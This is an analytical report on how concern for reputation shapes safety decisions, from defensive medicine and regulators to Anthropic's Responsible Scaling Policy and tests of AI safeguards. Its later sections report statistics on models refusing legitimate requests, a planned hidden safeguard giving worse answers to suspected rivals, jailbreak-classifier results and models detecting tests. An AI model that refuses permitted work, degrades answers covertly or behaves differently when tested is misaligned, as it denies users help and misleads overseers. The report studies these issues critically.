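Researchers found that medical spending was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, and they detected no harm to patients' health. In an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attributed much of the difference to fewer diagnostic tests. They said that defensive medicine is real but has a limited effect on national health spending.

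The lack of measurable harm suggests that the extra care was mostly wasted, though a small benefit could have gone undetected. The doctors may not have known this. A doctor who orders one more scan may sincerely believe it is worth doing, perhaps partly because of the last lawsuit in the department.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from reputation. Family members who sue over military care sue the government, not the individual doctor, so the doctor's own stake is probably the investigation and its effect on their career. That is closer to a reputational payoff than the threat of paying damages would be. But a hospital might set its own testing rules to protect its budget, and doctors would follow them whether or not they cared about their reputations.

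The military results resemble the case of a chatbot that refuses harmless questions. In both, a professional adds caution that an outsider can see, and someone else bears the burden. A 5% effect is much smaller than one would guess from how often doctors mention the problem. In a survey of 824 American physicians published by Studdert and colleagues in 2005, 93% reported practising defensive medicine. Both figures can be true, because a doctor who orders one needless test a month counts towards the 93% but adds very little to spending.

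### Regulators who avoid complaints

In the United States, state commissions regulate electricity companies' prices. When a company's costs fall, a commission that reviews its prices might lower household bills, but the company will fight the decision and publicize any mistakes. If the commission does nothing, the company will not complain, and customers may never learn that they could have paid less.

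Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models officials who care about the public but also want to avoid criticism. They therefore make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and hide their own mistakes. Officials who do not need reappointment soon should mind criticism less.

Leaver tested this with data on the commissions in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*. In the published version, states whose commissioners served longer terms had more price reviews and lower household electricity bills. This counts against capture, a common alternative explanation in which regulators gradually come to serve the companies they regulate, because longer terms should then have favoured the companies.

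Of the cases here, this one comes closest to showing how an invisible harm can persist, because nobody protests when commissioners don't open a review. However, the evidence is an association between states, and states with long terms may differ in other ways. The simplest alternative explanation is that commissioners who serve longer open more reviews because they have learned how to conduct them, or because they will be there to finish them.

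### Voters and disaster spending

Voters respond to natural disaster policy much as they respond to counterterrorism in Bueno de Mesquita's model, where they reward the measures they can see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data on disasters, government spending and election returns in the United States. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation before one. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of future damage.

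If a dollar of relief is worth roughly a dollar to the people who receive it, moving a dollar from preparation to relief loses about $14 in value. That gap in effectiveness would be far larger than any in football or basketball. According to Stanford GSB's *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*, spending on relief had increased 13 times since 1988, while spending on preparation had stayed flat.

The study measures how voters reward politicians, and inferring politicians' motives from it requires a further step. Relief might have grown because disasters became more expensive, or because it is hard in good conscience to refuse help to people who have lost their homes. Voters who receive relief may also be grateful for the money itself rather than for the visible concern it represents. Spending on preparation appears in public budgets, but people have no flood to remember when it works.

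Politicians may also misread the public. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that voters are more interested in preparation than legislators assume. Stated interest is not the same as votes, and Healy and Malhotra's evidence comes from actual elections. Still, politicians respond to the approval they expect, so if they misjudge voters, they can neglect preparation to help their reputation when doing so does not help it.

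### Asking managers directly

The studies so far infer motives from behaviour, but researchers can also ask decision-makers about their motives directly. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration for *C. Y. A*, asking about the ten most important decisions each had made in the past year. On average, managers reported that 2.5 of the ten were defensive, meaning that they had knowingly passed over the option they thought best for the organization. Such decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy.

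According to the Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019), poor handling of mistakes and a lack of open communication encouraged managers to make defensive decisions. That could mean that managers protect themselves because their colleagues punish error, or that managers who make many defensive decisions describe their workplace negatively.

A later experiment addressed this problem. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers at a large organization scenarios that varied whether people could speak up and admit mistakes without fear (psychological safety) and whether their leader was open and sincere. Managers made more defensive decisions when both were missing. A sincere leader made up for a lack of psychological safety, but gave no further benefit where people already felt safe. Artinger and colleagues also made a first estimate of what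 defensive decisions cost the organization in missed opportunities, which was 10.8% of its annual revenue.

These surveys are the only evidence here in which decision-makers report choosing an option they believed was worse. But memory is unreliable, and each manager decided which ten decisions were important and which option was best. Some would be ashamed to admit protecting themselves, which would make 2.5 too low, while others may blame fear for what was really a misjudgment, which would make it too high. A survey also misses anyone who has come to believe in the safer option, as the safety lead might with the filter. The revenue estimate is especially uncertain because nobody knows how the rejected options would have turned out. The managers' reports also don't distinguish between looking bad to the public and getting into trouble with a boss.

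### Which designs isolate reputation best

The basketball rule comes closest to changing only a person's record. Risk aversion cannot easily explain the response, because a heave was never a risk for the team, and old habits would have kept attempts low. The military study has a stronger statistical design because it includes a comparison group, which basketball lacks, and hospitals where doctors treat both kinds of patient. It ranks second only because liability combines reputation with legal and administrative pressure.

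The studies of coaches' job security rank next. They examine the right variable, but job security is not assigned at random, and the studies reach opposite results. Leaver's comparison of commissions has a similar weakness and fewer ways to rule out other explanations, such as experience. The 2025 scenario experiment controlled what it varied, but managers' answers about imaginary situations may not match what they do at work. The 2018 survey relies entirely on self-report. Healy and Malhotra provide good evidence about what observers reward but little about why officials respond. Romer's study measures an effectiveness gap better than the others do, but it would rank last because his data alone cannot separate fear of blame from risk aversion, habit or error.

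Much of this evidence depends on knowledge that AI developers do not have. Romer could calculate the value of a fourth-down attempt because three seasons of football supplied thousands of comparable plays, each with a result within seconds. Developers have no such record for thefts of model weights or catastrophic misuse, and a developer that prevents one may never find out. Football coaches also choose from a short list of options under fixed rules, while a safety lead may think of a measure that no one has tried, so identifying the best alternative is a matter of judgment. Developers and the public may also disagree about the goal, whereas everyone on a football team wants to win.

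These remedies are harder to apply at AI developers because it is often unclear which safety measure is the better choice. The NBA could safely stop counting missed heaves against players' individual shooting records because everyone knew that a heave was worth taking. If an AI company promised not to blame its staff for failures, they would be freer to choose dull security work over a more visible filter, but they could also be more careless, and the company often couldn't tell which had happened. Football coaches changed their decisions after independent analysts could show on the day of a game that a punt was a mistake, but nobody can yet judge most AI safeguards this way.

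## Company safety policies and insiders' accounts: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI developer had such a policy, and rewrote it in February 2026. The person who led the revision has given a first-hand account of how the policy changed work inside the company, for better and for worse.

### How the policy worked

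The policy required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

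Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that if the safeguards were late, the company would have to pause until they were ready.

The policy also had an escape clause, which widened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause was unconditional.

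### Embarrassment as a tool

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. In a post accompanying the new version, he said that one aim from the beginning had been to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that announces a standard and links it to safe development will find it embarrassing to fall short and will work to avoid that, even if the commitment is not unbreakable. Karnofsky also hoped that governments would turn companies' practices into law and that tests against thresholds would build agreement about the risks. He says a long voluntary pause was never a core goal.

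This approach deliberately uses a company's concern for its reputation. Outsiders can't inspect a company's network, but they can notice when the company admits to missing a standard or releases a model without claiming to have met one. A published standard can therefore give hidden work some reputational value. If the safety lead's employer had listed the dull security work in a public policy, the filter would have had less of an advantage over that work. But a policy adds this value only to the work it lists, and work it omits becomes less rewarding by comparison.

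### The weapons classifiers

Karnofsky credits the policy with one partial success. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get forbidden help out of a model) better than they would have without something very like the policy, at least for requests about chemical and biological weapons. The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check what users ask and what the chatbot answers, and block dangerous content. Karnofsky says researchers prioritised these largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks.

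Anthropic published tests of an early version of the classifiers at the start of 2025. They cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of ordinary traffic, the share of conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Running the model with the classifiers took about 24% more computing power. These are the company's own figures, and the jailbreak results measure only blocked attempts. Nobody knows how many attacks the classifiers have prevented, because that depends on how many people would otherwise have tried and succeeded.

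According to Karnofsky, much of the policy's effect was on coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and persuade partners that sold access to the models to run the same checks. These people had different managers and different opinions about what was dangerous. Having a public goal that the leadership supported settled many arguments, and one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, kept track of decisions that could affect that goal.

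Writing for outsiders also helped. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky says that collecting the information showed staff where the defences were weakest. Afterwards, people who wanted to loosen a safeguard often heard that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

His claim about what would have happened without the policy is hard to check. Anthropic also credits the policy with the classifiers, but the company's own account is not independent confirmation. It reports that some competitors have introduced classifiers for biological weapons too. They may have been copying Anthropic, or any large developer might have built such classifiers by then.

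Karnofsky is proud of the classifiers, which are a close real-life counterpart of the safety lead's filter, but he is also unsure whether they were the best use of the effort. He writes that strong protection on a few subjects might do less good than moderate protection on many.

### Security work that did not count towards the standard

The policy had a more doubtful effect on computer security. Karnofsky says it set off a concerted effort across the company to reach the ASL-3 security standard, and that Anthropic built up its capacity for security work faster as a result, which he thinks was good. But much of the effort went into a few controls that staff judged especially important for the standard. The main one was a limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. A large model's weights take up so much storage that a thief would need a long time to copy them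 out under this limit.

Karnofsky considers this limit a pretty good bet. He worries that it may have led Anthropic to underinvest in what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, meaning many small improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack. He is no longer sure that protecting weights deserves priority over other security work, and takes some of the blame for emphasizing it.

Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant preventing even technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets that lower requirement even without the data limit. The company settled the wording in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard. It said the weapons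 threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

The public could see neither the data limit nor the small improvements, but only the limit helped Anthropic declare that it had met a published standard. Holmström and Milgrom describe much the same problem with a building contractor who rushes the job because the homeowner pays for speed.

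Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company had repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, a number he considered typical of what AI tools were finding throughout the industry (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The number could suggest a backlog of unglamorous work, but if it was typical, it reflects the new tools more than Anthropic's earlier priorities. To judge those priorities, one would need to know how many of the flaws a well-funded team could have found in 2025.

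### Pressure on judgments of risk

Karnofsky's strongest criticism concerns the thresholds above ASL-3. People at Anthropic generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers for models at those levels, and the company's leaders thought that models might well cross the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions with a similar effect. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND describes the highest level of security for model weights as currently impossible.

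Deciding that a model had crossed one of these lines would therefore have severely damaged the company and, in Karnofsky's view, brought little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Such pressure could have influenced the judgments. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced in the policy's version history that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. In the same notice, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it was avoiding the work.

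Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. An example with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose that falling short of a standard would do a company 10 units of harm. Extra work that raises its chance of meeting the standard from 30% to 80% would prevent 5 units of harm on average, while work that raises the chance from 1% to 3% would prevent only 0.2. But a company with a 1% chance would avoid 9.9 units on average if an assessment found that its model hadn't reached the threshold at which the standard applies. So when a standard is harder to achieve, a company gains more from a lenient assessment compared with doing the work.

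He also warns that, in general, people who find a requirement unreasonable may meet its letter and ignore its purpose. He gives no example from Anthropic, but the company's own records contain a mild one. The first version of the policy required a full round of tests every three months. When Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024, it said the deadline had forced teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. Its review of the first year listed several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late, and said the extra days had improved the results. A company that wants looser rules has reason to give such accounts, but Anthropic gave this one well before the argument over the pause, and it seems unlikely to have invented a three-day delay.

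The third problem was fear of changing the policy. Karnofsky had thought of the 2023 text as a first draft, and he was frustrated that people treated any loosening as dishonourable. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. He thinks changing the policy should be somewhat difficult, but that it is bad for safety when people are afraid to admit mistakes. Critics could answer that a commitment has value only if it is hard to change.

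### What version 3.0 changed, and what came later

The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The table compares the new version with the one it replaced.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Late safeguards | Implied pause, with an escape clause | No general commitment to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
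| Security against state-level thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
| Future safety work | Tiers of required safeguards | Public Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Published risk assessment | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Overall Risk Report every three to six months |

Some conditional commitments to delay remain. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't match them. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

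Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI research and stated explicitly that the company could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model met this threshold if it could give significant help towards attacks far more damaging than COVID-19. A model now meets it if it can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, and the weapons need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

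The fourth revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), loosened some requirements and tightened others. Fully unredacted Risk Reports previously went to all staff with ordinary clearance, but now Anthropic only has to give them to a group of at least 200 employees. The company must now disclose when it has removed material from the public version. It also revised the AI research threshold again, so that a model doesn't cross it by speeding up research if overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been difficult to define.

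The Risk Reports do more than signal concern for safety. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), sets out eight numbered claims in its case that harm from misaligned models is unlikely, then lists ways the case could be wrong. Outsiders can dispute an argument in that form more easily than a bare assurance.

The Roadmap has produced results, though Anthropic judges most of them itself. By April the company had started the experimental security projects it had promised in February. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records another goal, to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic had been moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027 and finished in October 2026. Making the goal public may have helped staff focus on it, or the goal may have been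 easier than it sounded, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from consecutive days in November 2026, the month the company reached the AI research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 9 November, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it told investors that the company as a whole had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as acceleration already observed.

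Anthropic announced that it had crossed the line once doing so no longer implied a pause, which is what one would predict if Karnofsky was right about the old incentives. Other explanations are at least as good. Its models had improved a great deal since February, and a company selling shares takes a legal risk if it hides such progress. Anthropic was also under outside scrutiny. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR investigated Anthropic with unusual access and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed.

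### Critics of the change

Many people had understood the pause as a promise. One reader of Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the commitment, and that no one expects revisions to a "living document" to change its basic structure. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He suspected there was some truth in the complaints about broken promises, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. His own earlier writing supports both sides, since the same piece described such commitments as including delays when necessary and suggested escape clauses.

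Anthropic had already dropped another commitment, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first ASL-3 model without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had since defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. The March 2025 entry in the policy's changelog records the decision to drop the commitment, but few outsiders read changelogs, and a dropped commitment can only hurt a company's reputation if somebody notices.

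In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first of two posts, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but held that it had still broken them. He argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them would make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another later. In his view, the company was right to admit this, but the admission didn't undo the harm. In the second post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Since Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, its value depends on whether one trusts the company.

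Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research organization GovAI, disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already thought a real pause unlikely. In their view, keeping the commitment to pause would have meant either falling behind rivals or using the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks.

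Williams and Freund approve of the change conditionally, since its overall benefit will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and on whether other companies use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They note that the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards riskier for Anthropic's reputation. They don't expect the same alarm over a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk but defends the release. Anthropic also still largely evaluates its own work. They suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, which would have been cheap and easy to check.

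Others read the change as part of a broader retreat. In an exchange thezvi describes, the critic Nathan Calvin listed it alongside the company's spending on faster AI research and a separate compliance document that he said contained nothing binding on internal use of models.

### Did reputation distort the work, or did Anthropic remove a constraint?

The security episode comes closest to supporting the claim that reputation favours the wrong safety measures. Staff prioritised controls that would help Anthropic declare that it had met a public standard, possibly at the expense of broader improvements. But Karnofsky says only that he worries about this, and nobody has published an estimate of what each kind of work would have prevented, so the difference in effectiveness could be large or zero.

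The pressure on risk assessments came instead from a commercial motive, because declaring a threshold crossed would have required Anthropic to slow or stop its business. Reputation contributed by making the rule hard to ignore. If Anthropic had not cared about breaking a public commitment, it could have declared the threshold crossed and carried on.

The evidence about the pause is consistent with the policy constraining Anthropic as long as compliance was not too burdensome. Fear of missing a public standard helped to produce the classifiers, which Anthropic describes as a reasonable burden on its operations. When the next requirement threatened to delay development by years, the company changed the requirement and accepted some loss of trust. It evidently expected that keeping the commitment would do it more harm than breaking it.

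The change may still have been justified. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. If so, a pause by Anthropic could have been highly visible but done little for safety, or even reduced it, and pausing to avoid embarrassment would have put reputation ahead of safety. But the argument depends on a forecast of what rivals would do, and Anthropic profits if people accept it.

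Anthropic could have responded to the pressure on its own assessors by keeping the pause and letting outsiders decide when the threshold had been reached. In the second post on version 3.0, thezvi passes on a reader's argument that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, voluntary self-government isn't working. Karnofsky replied to a similar question that outside review is experimental and that suitable reviewers without ties to the company are scarce. The new policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

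Accounts of the reasons for the change differ somewhat. Karnofsky says that it was mainly about fixing design flaws. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, mainly cited competition. He told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. The headline also links the change to a deadline that the US defence secretary had set Anthropic over military use of its models. The timing suggests a link, but Karnofsky says he had been working on the rewrite for a year.

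Karnofsky has a large personal stake in how people judge these policies. He works for Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and was defending a policy that he had taken the lead in writing. Every fault he finds in the old version helps to justify the new one. He also wrote with hindsight, after it had become clear that strict regulation was not coming. Some of his statements reflect badly on him, such as his admission that he had overemphasized the security of model weights, and are more credible for that reason. His claims about distorted risk assessments are more convenient for the company, and outsiders can't check them.

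The critics have their own interests and are judging in hindsight. Several argued in 2023 that conditional promises would fail and that campaigners should press governments to slow AI development directly, so the episode lets them say they were right. Their complaint about what employees told them relies on memories of private conversations. But the wording of the 2025 policy supports them, since few people would read "a public commitment" as a plan that depended on what competitors did.

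### David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI

David Robinson, who led work on OpenAI's safety reports, said the company took too little care, which is a simpler problem. He had resigned by early October 2026 and called its safety culture "broken". He also remarked on the lack of colleagues from aviation or nuclear safety, a gap in expertise that fits his complaint. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

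Robinson resigned from a job producing the visible part of OpenAI's safety work, but he did not accuse the company of publishing its reports for show. A company can publish honest reports and still be careless, and it can neglect hidden work because it is in a hurry rather than because it is thinking about appearances. Someone who has just resigned in protest may judge a former employer harshly, but can also speak more freely than the people who stayed. OpenAI has an interest in appearing careful, and its general assurance does not address the point about expertise.

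## Tests of visible safeguards in AI products

Anyone who can use an AI product can test its safeguards, so there is far more evidence about how well visible safeguards work than about why companies chose them. A refusal, a high safety score or a restriction announced after a scandal can improve a developer's reputation before anyone knows how much harm it prevents. Testers can measure what such a safeguard stops, how it burdens users and sometimes whether another approach works better. They can't observe why the developer chose it, though the pattern of failures occasionally offers a clue.

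### Refusals of harmless requests

The short apology that the public sees when a model refuses can look careful even when the request was harmless. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process may be refused because of the word "kill". Researchers measure this over-refusal by writing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, along with requests that a model should refuse, and counting the refusals in each group. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) includes XSTest, an early set of such requests, among its five safety tests of 24 models.

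A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of dangerous requests. One remedy is to include harmless requests and subtract the percentage of them refused from the percentage of dangerous ones refused. A model that refuses everything then scores 100 − 100 = 0, the same as a model that answers everything, while one that refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones scores 85.

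*RefusalBench* (2026) put identical biology questions to recent models from many developers and found refusal rates from under 1%, for models including Amazon's Nova Pro, to about 95% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Across all models the rate was 30%, and in another 16% of cases the model complied only in part. Three models refused more than half of the questions written to be legitimate research requests. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, refused 58% of these questions but only 52% of the borderline ones, so it can't have been responding only to risk.

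GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1 on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test that gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. In both cases, a filter blocked every attack prompt before the model received it. The filters provide real protection, but the scores don't measure the models' own judgment or how many biologists with honest questions GPT-5.5 would refuse.

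Some refusals are hard to connect with any danger. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes an exercise in which an AI model plays a person another speaker is trying to persuade. Claude Opus 5 refused all 672 turns. One statement under discussion was that anti-ageing therapies should be available even if they are expensive.

Strict filters can also hurt the developer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, a writer asked Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the filter passed the question to a weaker model. Fable soon answered the same question normally. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Customers who connected their own software to the model got a refusal instead, which an evaluator could mark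 as a failure. A company that cared only about praise would have had good reason to choose a looser filter. Anthropic was worried about the model's hacking abilities, which matched those of a model it had decided not to release publicly.

Anthropic had also planned a hidden safeguard for Fable 5 that would give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing rival advanced models. The company disclosed the plan on page 13 of a technical document. After a day of angry criticism, it said it would instead openly switch those users to the weaker model. Public pressure for the visible version was justified in this case, because users of the hidden one could not have known when to distrust an answer.

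None of these tests shows that a developer made its model refuse harmless requests in order to protect its reputation. Crude filters, fear of lawsuits and sincere fear of a biological attack could all produce the same refusals. Refusal rates also varied widely among companies that all have reputations to protect. The tests do show that many refusals prevent no harm and that much of the burden falls on researchers with legitimate questions.

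### OpenAI's move to safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), published by OpenAI in August 2025, describes an alternative to training a model either to answer in full or to refuse. OpenAI gave o3, a model trained with the older method, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. It refused the one that sounded suspicious and fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise. Since anyone can reword a request, this kind of refusal is a poor defence against someone who means harm.

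Safe completion bases safety decisions on the content of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the question. The model can answer in full, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer. For example, it may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but no workable instructions. It still refuses someone who announces a plan to hurt people.

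During training, each answer earns a reward r = h × s, where h is its helpfulness and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. With invented scores for a question that could serve good or bad purposes, the rewards might be:

- Full dangerous instructions: 0.9 × 0 = 0
- A flat refusal: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- A useful general overview: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can't make up for a seriously unsafe answer. A flat refusal is safe but scores low, so the model learns to look for useful help it can safely give.

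Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the kind of safety training, then compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the first released model to use the new method, safe completion. They used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic and had an AI model grade four answers to each. In the controlled comparison, safe completion made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and made little difference to safety otherwise. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on ambiguous prompts and by ten on malicious ones.

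Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's content policy, also judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Models compared | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The one setback was that unsafe answers to malicious requests about crime rose slightly in the controlled comparison, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

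OpenAI was testing its own product, and some of the gain in helpfulness comes from the marking scheme, which gives a flat refusal the lowest possible score. GPT-5 Thinking also differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training. The controlled comparison is stronger evidence because both versions had the same amount of safety training. It is therefore a rare case in AI safety where a less conspicuous option worked better than a more conspicuous one for roughly the same effort.

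But OpenAI adopted the better option, which is hard to explain if concern for its reputation had kept it using flat refusals. It had a commercial reason to change, since customers prefer useful answers. It also said that refusing outright had suited its early models, which were less able to handle subtle cases, so the new option may have become better only as models improved. OpenAI made the change even though outsiders can easily recognize a refusal, while it takes an expert to judge whether an overview of virology reveals too much.

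Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Why refusal rates and single questions can mislead

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, a set of recommendations based on its experience of testing models rather than on a new experiment. Its basic advice is to ask whether a model did the right thing in response to a given input, which could be to answer, answer in part or refuse.

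A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would not give people the sympathy and directions to human help they need. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as writing that declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". Anthropic recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal together. Its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme, makes the same recommendation.

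Tests that ask a single question can mislead because people often get harmful help gradually. Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an effort to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question seems innocent, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently every time. The model under test fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate reply.

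Failing a whole conversation for one bad reply makes a large difference to the score. If a model gives a bad reply 2% of the time, and each reply is independent of the others, it would pass 98% of single-question tests but only about 82% (0.98¹⁰) of ten-reply conversations. A lower score on long conversations therefore doesn't prove that the model's judgment gets worse as they go on, although users who have long conversations face a higher risk either way.

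Earlier figures from Anthropic on conversations about suicide and self-harm show how much a single-message test can hide. The table gives the share of appropriate responses from three of its 2025 models:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Older conversations continued from the middle | 36% | 73% | 91% |

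The models performed almost identically on single messages, but on the hardest test, Opus 4.5 did well two and a half times as often as Opus 4.1. The improvement doesn't seem to have come from refusing more, because the models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests. These are the company's own tests, but the hardest one made its older model look worse than the single-message test did.

The part of this work that users see is a banner on Claude's website that offers helplines when a conversation suggests someone is at risk. The banner may be useful, but an observer can't tell from it how the model will reply ten messages later.

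An independent group, Transluce, reported a much larger test in August 2026, with over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models did much better than older ones when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes did poorly in less clear cases, such as requests for stories or role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users realistic by sharing anonymized information about real conversations. One weakness of simulations is that some models can detect when they are being tested.

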